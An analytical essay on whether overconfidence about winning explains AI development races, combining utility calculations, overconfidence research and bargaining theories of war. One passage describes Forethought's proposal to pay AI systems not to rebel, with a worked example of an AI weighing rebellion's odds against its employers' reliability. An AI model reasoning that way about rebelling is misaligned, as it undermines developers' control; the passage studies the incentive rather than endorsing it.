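# Overconfidence about winning as a cause of racing despite risk aversion

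## The case for a guaranteed share, and how beliefs about winning can defeat it

Overconfidence about winning is one explanation for contests that leave both sides worse off than an agreement would have. States that go to war nearly always think they can win, and at least one of them is wrong. Johnson (2004), in *Overconfidence and War*, traces that error to leaders' exaggerated faith in their own side. Governments and companies may likewise race to build the most powerful AI systems because each overestimates its chance of coming first, even though they dislike risk and would do better by sharing the results.

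Racing usually isn't the sensible choice for a cautious actor, so we need to explain why one would race.

### Why a cautious actor should take the split

Suppose two rivals can each develop AI that would make the world vastly richer. They can agree to divide the gains equally, which gives each a guaranteed share that doesn't depend on winning a race. Or they can race to be first to a decisive AI capability, accepting cost and danger to do so, and the winner takes all the gains.

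Satisfaction rises with wealth, but each additional dollar adds less than the one before. A person's first million dollars, which can pay for a house and a secure old age, improves their life much more than their fiftieth million. Economists call this pattern concave utility, and it makes an actor risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, gives the example of an agent that chooses a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, but the agent turns it down because the last $60 matters less to it than the first $40.

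The two rivals face the same choice on a larger scale. At even odds, racing gives each of them half the total on average, while splitting guarantees them that half. Gaining the second half is worth less to each rival than keeping the first, so racing is the worse option even without counting the wasted money, the skipped safety tests and the chance of war.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued since at least 2018 that advanced AI makes this reasoning much stronger. He made the argument that year in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A "Pareto improvement" leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the range of outcomes in which every party gains a great deal.

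His illustration starts with two parties who each hold half of a stock of resources. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with less than a third of what it started with, so it has strong reason to fight. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, one party can take the same 90% without ruining the other, whose remaining 10% is 200 times what it started with.

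Taking a larger share also brings the greedy side less than one might expect. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), an essay that reuses the talk's title, Drexler measures satisfaction on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling adds the same amount. Moving from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as moving from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, a party gains nearly twelve times as much satisfaction from a thousandfold growth in its holdings as from then raising its share from half to nine-tenths.

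On a logarithmic scale, however, going from half to nine-tenths of the total is worth the same whether the total has grown by 50% or a thousandfold, so abundance does not reduce the temptation to grab more. Drexler answers in a footnote that people judge a windfall from their current position, so most would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a fortune they have yet to receive. That seems right as psychology, but the argument doesn't need it. Abundance also gives each party more to lose by starting a fight, since it could lose the thousandfold gain along with the extra share. Drexler said in the talk that "If you fight over stuff, you probably lose", and that the winner doesn't get much either.

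Drexler (2025) defends a version of the claim "you probably lose" at length in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Experts disagree even about what present AI systems can do, and new algorithms keep upsetting forecasts based on counts of computing hardware. Rivals work in secret and may have stolen more than their victims know. Volt Typhoon, for example, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023, had gone undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years. A technical lead also may not become a military one, because new weapons have often surprised the armies that first used them. Drexler concludes that no actor can have "high, justifiable confidence" of winning an AI arms race, and that nobody can count on the uncertainty to clear later. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the whole position, describes a bid for dominance as a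 bet against unknowns that will probably last until it is too late to change course.

Drexler grants that some motives persist despite abundance. A larger total cannot satisfy everyone who wants to rank above others or have power over them. A state may also refuse a generous half because it fears what its rival will do with the other half. Drexler writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and he looks to verification and defensive weapons for security.

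### Justified confidence and actual confidence

Drexler's case rests on how much confidence in winning is justifiable given the evidence, but actors choose based on the confidence they actually have. A government that puts its chance of winning at 90% may prefer the race to a guaranteed half even though its utility is concave, whether or not the evidence supports that estimate. The case for the split therefore implicitly assumes that the people in charge hold roughly the beliefs their evidence warrants. The next section works out how confident an actor must be to prefer the race, which depends on its risk aversion and the size of the share on offer.

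The uncertainties Drexler lists don't guarantee that premise. Two sides can each read the same thin evidence in their own favour, even though uncertainty ought to make them modest. Drexler does worry about misperception, and says a side that "rightly or wrongly" believes it is losing might resort to extreme measures, perhaps nuclear ones. He says less about a side that wrongly believes it is winning.

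The same difficulty arises in Forethought's proposal to pay AI systems a wage so that they have no reason to rebel against their developers. In one worked example, the AI's satisfaction levels off so fast that owning the universe is hardly better than owning a few hundred dollars. The AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and gives its employers a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay, so an offer of about $394 is enough to buy its cooperation. Yet Forethought concedes that an AI would rebel, whatever the wage, if it thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than its employers were to pay. This holds even for the extremely risk-averse AI in the example. The example also shows that "guaranteed" is an idealisation, because a share's value to the recipient depends on their trust that it will arrive.

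### Three errors under one name

The word "overconfidence" covers several mistakes, so calling actors overconfident does not necessarily mean that they overrate their chances in a race. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts these mistakes into three types, and *Overconfidence*, an online chapter on behavioural economics, gives an everyday example of each. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance or chances are better than they are. Professional golfers, for example, typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, as when 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Overprecision is being too certain that one's judgments are right. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, they are right only about half the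 time.

The older and looser term "positive illusions" comes from *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) and refers to the common tendency to overrate one's qualities, control over events and future. People remember their performance on a task as better than it was. They also show an illusion of control, acting as if they have more control over dice they throw themselves. They think they are more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job or have a gifted child. Two findings in the review give reason to doubt that high stakes make people more realistic. People overestimate their future performance more often when the task matters more to them, and they rank their own group above others even when almost nothing connects its members.

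Taylor and Brown acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from experiments on college students, but they add that researchers have found all three illusions in other populations. After the psychologists Colvin and Block criticised the thesis, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (Taylor and Brown, 1994) defended both the claim that people's perceptions are biased in their own favour, which is the only part that matters for racing, and the claim that this bias benefits them.

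A more serious problem is that the errors do not reliably occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 short trivia quizzes, ranging from easy to very hard, and paid them for accurately guessing their own scores and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, people averaged 8.86 out of 10 and guessed 8.64, slightly underestimating themselves, but placed themselves about half a point too high relative to others. On the hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 and guessed 1.50, but placed themselves 1.36 points too low. Across the 18 quizzes, the more people overestimated their scores, the less they overplaced themselves (a correlation of −0.64). Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that people were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time.

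Moore and Healy explain this pattern by people's limited information, without assuming vanity. People know imperfectly how well they have done, and they know even less about how others have done. When people have little information, their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected a score of 5 and then takes a very hard quiz will lower their guess about their own score a good deal, but will lower their guess about everyone else's by less. They will then overestimate their own score and still believe that others beat them.

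Overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, matters a great deal here because winning a race means doing better than somebody else. The driving statistic concerns a task that most adults find easy, and Moore and Healy point out that the most striking cases of overplacement come from easy tasks. Beginners, who find driving hard, think they are worse than average. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant estimated only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Two such opponents would each expect to lose. Building an AI system more capable than any before it is presumably more like the Amazon quiz than like driving. If the pattern carries over, a laboratory would overrate its own progress but overrate its rivals' progress even more, and so would be too pessimistic about winning. The pattern might carry over poorly,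 because the people who run AI laboratories have years of experience and chose to enter the field, while the quiz-takers were answering questions chosen to be hard.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard whose chances of winning depend on the capability gap between them and on how uncertain the outcome is. As the uncertainty approaches zero, even the smallest lead guarantees a win; as it rises, the frontrunner's chance of winning drops. An overprecise actor, meaning one that underrates the uncertainty, will therefore be too hopeful if it believes it is ahead and too pessimistic if it believes it is behind, so a study showing that officials are overprecise does not show that they overrate their own side.

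Much of the older research cannot separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of one's knowledge. About three-quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy reviewed asked people how sure they were of single answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. With questions of this kind, both errors produce the same number.

### What would count as evidence

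The most direct support would be private estimates, recorded before the outcome, in which rivals for a single prize give themselves chances that add up to more than 100%, since at least one of them must then be too hopeful. The timing matters because people tend to diagnose overconfidence after a failure, yet someone who correctly estimates a 60% chance of winning still loses four times in ten. Public statements are poor substitutes because rivals may overstate their chances to reassure investors or deter adversaries. Taylor and Brown cite research in which people rated themselves at least as favourably in private as in public, but those people did not have these incentives.

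The hypothesis also requires that high estimates of the chance of winning cause actors to race. Actors with higher estimates should race more often than others with similar stakes and attitudes to risk, and an actor who lowers their estimate should become more willing to accept a share. It would count against the hypothesis if people corrected their estimates and kept racing just as before, if they became confident only after deciding to race, as a way of justifying the decision, or if decision-makers facing hard tasks and able rivals were as pessimistic as the students were about Amazon plants.

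Racing alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, because actors with accurate beliefs can race too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development can be a dilemma in which each actor gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Fear of losing is another possible cause, consistent with the main finding that gives *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) its title. One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether each actor would sign an agreement that nobody could break. Actors in Dasdan's dilemma would sign it, as would most actors who race because they fear losing, but an actor confident enough of winning would refuse.

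## How much optimism it takes to outweigh risk aversion

How confident of winning an actor must be before it refuses an agreement depends on three payoffs: its guaranteed share under the agreement (s), what it would hold after winning the race (w), and what it would hold after losing (l). It also depends on how the actor's satisfaction rises with its resources. The function u describes this relationship, so u(s) is the actor's satisfaction with the guaranteed share.

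If the actor puts its chance of winning at p, racing gives it the winner's satisfaction with probability p and the loser's with probability 1 − p. On average, racing is therefore worth

p × u(w) + (1 − p) × u(l).

The actor prefers to race when this is more than u(s). Solving for p gives the break-even probability, p*, which is the believed chance of winning above which the actor races:

p* = [u(s) − u(l)] / [u(w) − u(l)]

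The numerator is how much better the share is than losing, and the denominator is how much better winning is than losing. If the share gets the actor nine-tenths of the way from a loser's satisfaction to a winner's, the actor will race only if it believes its chance of winning is above 90%.

### An equal split

Suppose the winner of a race gets the whole prize, of size 1, and the loser gets nothing, while an equal split gives each side 0.5. An actor with linear utility, which values every unit of resources the same, breaks even between racing and splitting when its probability of winning is 0.50. An evenly matched actor with linear utility will therefore race if it is even slightly too optimistic.

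If satisfaction is the square root of resources, a simple example of concave utility, then half the prize brings about 71% of the satisfaction of the whole, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. The actor therefore races only if it believes its chance of winning is above 0.71. If racing also destroys a fifth of the prize, the winner gets 0.8, whose square root is about 0.89, and the break-even probability rises to 0.71/0.89, or about 0.79.

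Logarithmic utility, Drexler's measure of satisfaction, makes an actor even more cautious. It also makes total ruin infinitely bad, so an actor that would be left with nothing if it lost would race only if it was certain to win. If the loser instead keeps 1% of the prize, the break-even probability of winning is 0.85, because falling from half the prize to 1% halves the actor's share more than five times, while winning doubles it only once.

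| Utility | Loser's payoff | Break-even probability | If racing destroys a fifth of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Square root | 0 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Economists measure the curvature of utility with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer this number from how people spread their spending over time. Published estimates run too high because journals and researchers favour some results over others. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. At a value of 2, with the loser keeping 1%, the break-even probability is 0.99.

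That would make racing almost impossible to justify, but the evidence concerns ordinary consumption. A government competing for power over other governments may value the second half of the prize much more than a household values its second million dollars.

Two published calculations deal with AI directly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models the United States and China competing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the winner to take all future resources. Both countries have logarithmic utility, and the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each country prefers an equal split unless it believes its chance of winning is above about 92.5%.

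Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, get a lower figure. They propose building tamper-resistant checks into AI chips so that countries can verify each other's compliance with an agreement, and they ask when a country would still cheat. In their example, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0. An uncontrolled race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which they count as no worse than losing. A country should then cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning, if no catastrophe occurs, is above 0.74.

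They chose the value of 1.5 by judgment rather than measurement, as a compromise between two kinds of state. Winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as the agreement to states that value resources linearly, but barely more than the agreement to states that care little for anything beyond their present position. The value happens to be close to the square-root case, where the whole prize is worth 1.41 times as much as half of it.

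On these figures, an evenly matched actor turns down an equal split only if it overrates its chance of winning by about 20 percentage points under square-root utility, or by 35 or more under logarithmic utility. A favourite needs a smaller error. If its true chance is 65%, overrating it by 7 points is enough under square-root utility. But a favourite can also ask for more than half, so its options aren't limited to an equal split or a race.

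### When the split can vary

The political scientist James Fearon called the divisions that both sides prefer to fighting the "bargaining range." *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two sides are dividing $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both are better off with any division that gives each side at least $31. Risk aversion widens the range. If both sides are risk-averse, both will prefer some division to fighting even when fighting costs nothing.

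An example in the mathematics lecture *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* can be used to work out how much risk aversion widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Two nations have a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, and each loses a fifth of the satisfaction of total victory by fighting. With linear utility, both prefer peace if the weaker nation gets between 20% and 60% of what is in dispute. With square-root utility, which is risk-averse, the range is 4% to 84%. If both nations strongly enjoy risk, with satisfaction equal to the square of resources, no division suits both, even though their beliefs about the war are accurate. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, though Hitler may be an exception.

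Now suppose that the two sides disagree about their chances. Take square-root utility again, with a prize of 1, nothing for the loser and no other cost of racing. Side A believes its chance of winning is pA. It will accept a share only if the square root of that share is at least pA, which means the share must be at least pA². Side B likewise needs at least pB². There is only one prize to divide, so no deal exists when

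pA² + pB² > 1.

If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5, their beliefs add up to 1.3. A needs at least 0.64 of the prize and B needs at least 0.25, so they can still agree on any division that gives A between 0.64 and 0.75. If A's estimate rises to 0.9, it needs at least 0.81. Their minimum shares then add up to 1.06, which is more than the whole prize, so no division will satisfy both. With linear utility and costless racing, no deal is possible if the two beliefs add up to more than 1.

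Whether a deal is possible also depends on how the optimism is distributed. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.7 leave room for a narrow deal, because each side needs only a 0.49 share, but beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 leave none, even though both pairs add up to 1.4. An actor that is nearly certain of winning will give up almost nothing, so its rival has to be quite pessimistic to accept what remains. If one side's belief is 0.9, the other's has to be below about 0.44.

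The two sides may also struggle to find a split that both prefer to racing, even when one exists. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5, A would reject an even split, and B has to offer nearly two-thirds of the prize to a rival it considers no stronger than itself. B would gain from making this offer because A will otherwise race, but B may not know how confident A is, or may find the terms humiliating.

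Logarithmic utility leaves much more room for error. Forethought's US–China example assumes that the two countries agree about the odds, but the same calculation works when they disagree. At even odds, each would accept as little as 100 of the 10,000 units, leaving 9,800 to bargain over. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, each demands about 3,980 units, and they can still make a deal even though their probabilities add up to 1.8. At 0.93, each demands about 5,250, and no deal is possible. If one country puts its chance at 0.99, it demands about 9,120, and a rival that puts its own chance at 0.75 will not accept the rest.

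Risk aversion can offset a lot of overconfidence, so two mildly optimistic rivals with concave utility should still be able to settle. Overconfidence explains a race only if one or both sides greatly overestimate their chances of winning, or if their utility is close to linear over the prize.

Companies must be more overconfident to prefer racing when they have more rivals. If four evenly matched companies with square-root utility split the prize equally, each would get a quarter of it, which gives half the utility of the whole prize. A company would therefore prefer to race only if it believed its chance of winning was above 50%, twice its true chance of 25%. With only two companies, the threshold is about 1.4 times the true chance.

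### How different errors change the estimate

Overplacement raises p directly, while overestimating one's own progress raises it only if the actor doesn't overrate its rival's progress by as much.

Overprecision pushes p towards 1 for an actor that thinks it is ahead and towards 0 for one that thinks it is behind. Its effect on a deal therefore depends on whether the rivals agree about who is ahead.

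Suppose two laboratories each believe they are slightly ahead. Each laboratory's uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve, and the lead it believes it has is 0.3 standard deviations. Each then puts its chance of winning at about 62%. With square-root utility, both would still accept an equal split. If overprecision halves each laboratory's uncertainty without changing the lead it believes it has, each puts its chance at about 73%, and no deal is acceptable to both.

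If the laboratories agree about who is ahead, the same overprecision does much less harm. The leader's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 62% to 73%, and the laggard's falls from 38% to 27%. The estimates still add up to 100%, so there is always a division that both would accept. The leader now demands at least 53% of the prize, which rules out an equal split, but the laggard will accept 8% instead of 15%. Overprecision can therefore make a pessimist settle for worse terms than the evidence warrants.

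Moore and Healy report that overprecision goes with smaller errors of overestimation and overplacement. People who are too sure of their estimates may therefore be less wrong about where they stand, so simply adding the two errors together would be a mistake.

### Mistakes about the payoffs

An actor that correctly judges its chance of winning can still race by mistake if it misjudges what it would win or lose.

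An actor with square-root utility has a lower break-even probability if it exaggerates how much more a sole winner would get than the partners to an agreement would. If it wrongly thinks that sole control would double the total to be had, half of the original prize is worth only half as much to it as victory, and its break-even probability falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Aarne and Petrie find a similar sensitivity in their own result, where raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 cuts the threshold from 0.74 to about 0.56. Exaggerating the value of AI in general leaves the break-even probability unchanged under square-root utility if the loser gets nothing, because it raises the prize and the guaranteed share in the same proportion.

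The worse an actor thinks losing would be, the more attractive a reliable share becomes and the higher the break-even probability. If the loser would keep a tenth of the prize and the winner nine-tenths, the break-even probability under square-root utility is 0.62 instead of 0.71, so the actor has less reason to settle. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the losing state can likewise keep some benefits that spill over from the winner's AI. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, and that a milder defeat would make cheating more tempting.

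This also gives Drexler's argument from abundance some force under logarithmic utility. If the prize and the share both grow a thousandfold while the loser's holdings stay the same, the break-even probability in the logarithmic example rises from 0.85 to 0.94. It stays at 0.85 if the loser's holdings also grow a thousandfold.

Fear of losing favours settlement only if the actor trusts its rival to keep the agreement. If the actor assigns probability q to the rival keeping it, and a broken agreement would leave the actor no better off than losing the race, its break-even probability of winning is q × p*. With square-root utility, 80% trust lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.57. In Forethought's example of an AI paid not to rebel, p* is very close to 1 once the wage is large enough, so only the chance of winning and q matter.

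Finally, an actor may underestimate the danger of racing. In the model that Aarne and Petrie use, with winning worth 1.5, a risk of catastrophe above one in three makes cheating not worthwhile even for a country that is sure of winning. (Their stated condition would put this limit at two in three, but their inequality gives one in three.) They point out that a country with a secure lead could use some of it to improve safety, so the model goes too far in ruling out cheating when the risk is high. In the model, a country that faced a 40% risk but believed it was 5% would think cheating worthwhile at any chance of winning above 0.70.

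Such a country might be right about its position in the race but wrong about whether it could control the AI it built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss the danger of AI escaping human control as science fiction because they have never experienced it.

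## Whether rational rivals can both expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If each side expects to win, each may reject the terms that the other would offer. Rivals have this mutual optimism when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one.

Biased rivals can easily both expect to win. It is harder to see how rational rivals could, because each can see that the other also expects to win and may have good reasons. Inspections and shared data might be enough to end a race between rivals who disagree only because they keep secrets from each other, but they might do little if the rivals are overconfident.

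### When a disagreement rules out a deal

Fearon treats war as a failure of bargaining. Because war harms both sides, there is normally a range of deals that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find such a deal, not only that each expected to gain more from war than it would lose.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and fighting would cost it cA. With linear utility, fighting is worth pA − cA to A, so A will accept no smaller share than that. B will likewise accept no less than pB − cB. No deal is possible when these two minimum shares add up to more than the whole prize, which happens when

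pA + pB − 1 > cA + cB.

The left side measures how much the rivals disagree, and the right side is the combined cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two rivals are dividing $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no division could satisfy both. If each put its chance of winning at 65%, each would demand at least $45, and they could still settle.

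The costs in this formula are fractions of the prize. If the prize is worth V, and fighting costs the two sides KA and KB in money, the condition becomes

(pA + pB − 1) × V > KA + KB.

Suppose the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.1, and fighting would cost them $20 million in total. If the prize is worth $100 million, the disagreement is worth $10 million, which is less than the cost of fighting, so they can settle. If the prize is worth $1 billion, the disagreement is worth $100 million and they can't. A small disagreement can therefore prevent a deal when the stakes are high. Advanced AI would be an enormous prize, but some costs of racing grow with the prize, since a catastrophe could destroy all of it. Concave utility also makes a deal possible despite larger disagreements, as the previous section showed.

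### Secrets, and reasons to keep them

Fearon considers three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win. Leaders may be biased, for example because they believe nationalist talk about the courage of their soldiers. Analysts may study the same evidence and reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may know things the other doesn't, such as its war plans.

Under the strict definition of rationality that Fearon uses, rational rivals can disagree only if at least one has information the other lacks. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs, which economists call the common prior assumption. Blainey's explanation doesn't meet this standard, because he traced optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact."

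Secrets alone don't explain a war. A leader who knows that the enemy has secrets should realise that their own estimate is unreliable. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, because an agreed estimate would reveal deals that both prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore adds that states have reasons to hide or distort what they know. A state may win concessions by exaggerating its strength, and it may ruin its plans by revealing them.

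His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely claimed to be stronger, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI company with a better training method faces a similar problem if it can't prove its lead without giving the method away.

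Verbal claims of strength are unconvincing because a weak state would make them too. A state can show that it is serious by mobilising troops, which a weak state would be less willing to do, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

### Rivals who agree about the odds

Two sides can also fight even when they agree exactly about who would win. A commitment problem can cause this, when a deal that both sides like today fails because one of them will later be able to break it. Fearon uses this idea to explain preventive wars, in which a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger.

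Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing an income of one unit a year. Each values a unit next year at 0.9 units today, so the whole stream of income is worth 10 units. B has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on, and war would cost it one unit. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 units to B. If B waits, fighting next year will be worth only 2 units, and A, by then stronger, will offer B no more than that. Even if A lets B keep all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 2.8 units to B. A would gain by promising B more in later years, but B has no reason to expect A to keep the promise.

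An advantage from striking first can cause the same trouble. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, peace can hold without outside enforcement only if the combined costs of war are at least 30% of the prize.

Nobody in these examples is overconfident, so commitment problems are a rival explanation for racing. This explanation is a serious one for AI because a country that reached a decisive capability first might be able to break any agreement.

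### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Fearon shows how secrets can keep two sides from finding a deal. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that secrets can't make two rational sides both choose to fight when either could have peace instead. They illustrate the argument with a dice game.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number. The winner gains one point, the loser loses one, and a tie is worth nothing. Each player also pays a small fee if they bet.

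Alice might decide to bet whenever she rolls a 4 or higher, since those numbers are more likely to win than lose against a random roll. But if Bob thinks the same way, he bets only when he has at least a 4, so Alice can never do better than tie with a 4. She should bet only on a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and lose their fees, so neither player should ever bet.

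Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that the two sides share a common prior, that war happens only if both choose it, and that both know when it is about to happen. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on which side chose it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take all the situations in which both sides would choose war. In each of them, A's expected chance of winning, minus its costs, must be at least as large as the share it expects from a settlement.
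2. If this is true whatever A has learned, it is also true on average across all these situations.
3. The same is true of B, and the average covers the same situations, because both sides know when war is coming.
4. Across these situations, the two sides' average chances of winning add up to exactly 1, and so do their average shares. Adding the two conditions together then implies that 1 minus the costs of war is at least 1, which is impossible.

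In a closely related theorem published in 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a common prior cannot "agree to disagree." If their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Economists later used similar reasoning to show that rational traders won't bet against each other merely because they have different information. Fey and Ramsay's version requires only that the two sides know both are about to fight, not that they know each other's estimates.

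Under the theorem's assumptions, even leaders who ignore unwelcome news won't fight a war of mutual optimism, as long as they never rule out the truth and their mistakes follow a certain pattern. An abstract example in Fey and Ramsay's appendix shows what happens when the mistakes don't fit that pattern, and it is easier to understand as a story about a new weapon.

Suppose a leader has a weapon with a 43% chance of working. If it works, the leader will win. Otherwise it has one of two equally likely faults and the leader will lose. If the weapon works, the engineers say so. If it has a fault, they report only that it doesn't have the other one. A careful leader who heard such a report would realize that the weapon had failed, because the engineers would otherwise have confirmed success. A careless leader only rules out the fault they mention and puts the chance of winning at 60%. The careless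 leader is therefore always at least 60% confident, even though the weapon works only 43% of the time. A rival who knows only the overall odds puts its own chance of winning at 57%, so the two estimates add up to at least 117% and war is possible.

If the leader had instead ignored all the engineers' reports of problems, their estimate would have stayed at 43% and the two sides could have settled. A leader is dangerous when they use bad news to eliminate some ways of losing but not others.

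### Whether either side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can choose peace on its own. A state can't turn down an invasion the way a trader can turn down a bet. In the paper's example, each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize in the fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to both. The available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumption it can't, because its rival can choose the settlement. Neither side has private information, so the peace doesn't come from what they infer from each other's behaviour.

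This objection also seems right for AI, because a company that would prefer not to race can't stop its rival from racing, even if it stays out itself.

Slantchev and Tarar's own explanation relies on what they call the risk-return trade-off. Suppose a challenger has a 75% chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 25% chance if it is weak, and only the challenger knows which it is. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, whoever won. A strong challenger will therefore accept no less than 0.65 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.15. The defender can make only one offer. Offering 0.65 guarantees peace. Offering 0.15 leaves the defender with much more if the challenger is weak, but leads to war if it is strong. The low offer is better for the defender on average if it thinks the chance that the challenger is strong is below about 71%.

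The defender in this example knows the odds and makes no mistake. It gambles because it can't learn the challenger's strength by asking, as a weak challenger would claim to be strong. Private information about strength can therefore cause a war between rational rivals.

Fey and Ramsay doubt that such a war counts as a war of mutual optimism. Once the challenger refuses the low offer, the defender knows its opponent is strong and would like to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if there are more than two possible kinds of challenger, the defender may still be optimistic after a refusal. They add that a defender that could always reopen talks would never have to concede anything.

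In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) also object that Slantchev and Tarar call the defender optimistic whenever it is hopeful enough to make the low offer, which makes the link between optimism and war true by definition. They add that once the defender is hopeful enough to make this offer, war becomes less likely as it grows more hopeful. The low offer leads to war 70% of the time if the chance that the challenger is strong is 70%, but only 10% of the time if that chance is 10%.

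Well-founded hope makes war rarer in this model, but overconfidence can make it likely. Suppose there is really an 80% chance that the challenger is strong. A defender who knew this would make the generous offer, and there would be no war. A defender who believed the chance was 60% would make the low offer and face an 80% chance of war.

### Wars between pessimists

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) drop the assumption that war requires both sides' consent. They show that if either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is never necessary for war. Whenever wars between two optimists occur in their model, so do wars in which at least one side is not optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are there, but either could have switched it on alone.

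Two countries can go to war even when both are pessimistic about winning. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) reuses an example in which peace gives each country half the prize. Each country has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. A sound country has a 65% chance of beating a weak one, and countries of the same kind are evenly matched. A sound country that doesn't know whether its rival is weak therefore puts its chance of winning at 55%. If war causes it losses equal to a tenth of the prize, it can expect 45% of the prize from fighting and 50% from peace, so it should prefer peace.

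But suppose the country expects every sound rival to attack. If the rival is sound, there will be a war whatever the country does, so its own decision matters only if the rival is weak. Fighting a weak rival is worth 0.55, so the country attacks. When both countries reason this way, the chance of war is eight in nine. Peace is also possible in this example if each country expects the other to hold back, whether the other is sound or weak.

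A rival's reluctance to fight should make a country more confident of winning, just as a rival's willingness to fight should make it less confident. This argument applies only partly to racing, because a laboratory whose rival is already racing must still choose between racing and falling behind. It therefore can't base its choice only on the cases in which its rival is weak.

### When rivals start from different beliefs

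Rivals may not share a common prior. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modeled this possibility in 2004, and war was one possible result, according to Fey and Ramsay.

Fey and Ramsay also prove that any model in which rivals share a prior but process information badly has an equivalent model in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa. A leader's overconfidence in their own side can therefore be modeled as either too high an initial estimate or a misreading of the evidence, and the predicted choices are the same. Fey and Ramsay prefer to model the flawed reasoning, because differing priors describe a disagreement without explaining where it came from.

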